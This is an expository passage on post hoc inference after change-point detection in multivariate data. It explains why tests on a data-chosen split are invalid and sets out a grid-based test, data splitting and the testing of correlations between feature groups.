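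A follow-up test on the same data can be misleading. Suppose an operator searches an unchanged series for the date that gives the biggest difference between one feature's average before and after it, then runs an ordinary test at level 0.05 on that split. If the search covers the middle 70% of the series, the test will reject about a third of the time.

In *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection*, Ouerfelli, Arlot and colleagues (2026) study how to tell whether a detected change affected one or both of two groups of features chosen in advance. They assume that, with high probability, the detection method finds the right number of changes and dates each to within δ time steps. Leaving out δ steps on either side of each estimated date then separates the data from before and after each change. But the estimated dates still depend on the data, so an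 ordinary test on the remaining data is not valid.

One of their solutions is to try many possible dates. A comparison around one change depends on up to three dates: the change itself and its neighbors on either side. Trying every combination takes (2δ + 1)³ tests, or 9,261 if δ is 10. Their grid-based test considers only dates at regular intervals, which leaves 27 combinations if the spacing is 10 steps. One safe way to combine such tests is to report a change in a group only if all of them reject. The true dates, rounded to the grid, are among the combinations and do not depend on the data, so the test that uses them is valid, and a false report can occur only if that test rejects by chance.

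Their other solution is to split the data, using one part to find the date and the other to test the groups. An operator of a live system can do this more easily by choosing the suspicious features from today's traffic and testing them on tomorrow's. This delays the result by a day and works only if the shift lasts.

Testing each group separately misses new correlations between groups, just as testing each feature separately misses new correlations between features. If features 1 and 2 are in different groups, a test on all the features could detect their new correlation, but neither follow-up test would. To trace it, the operator also has to test the correlations between the groups.
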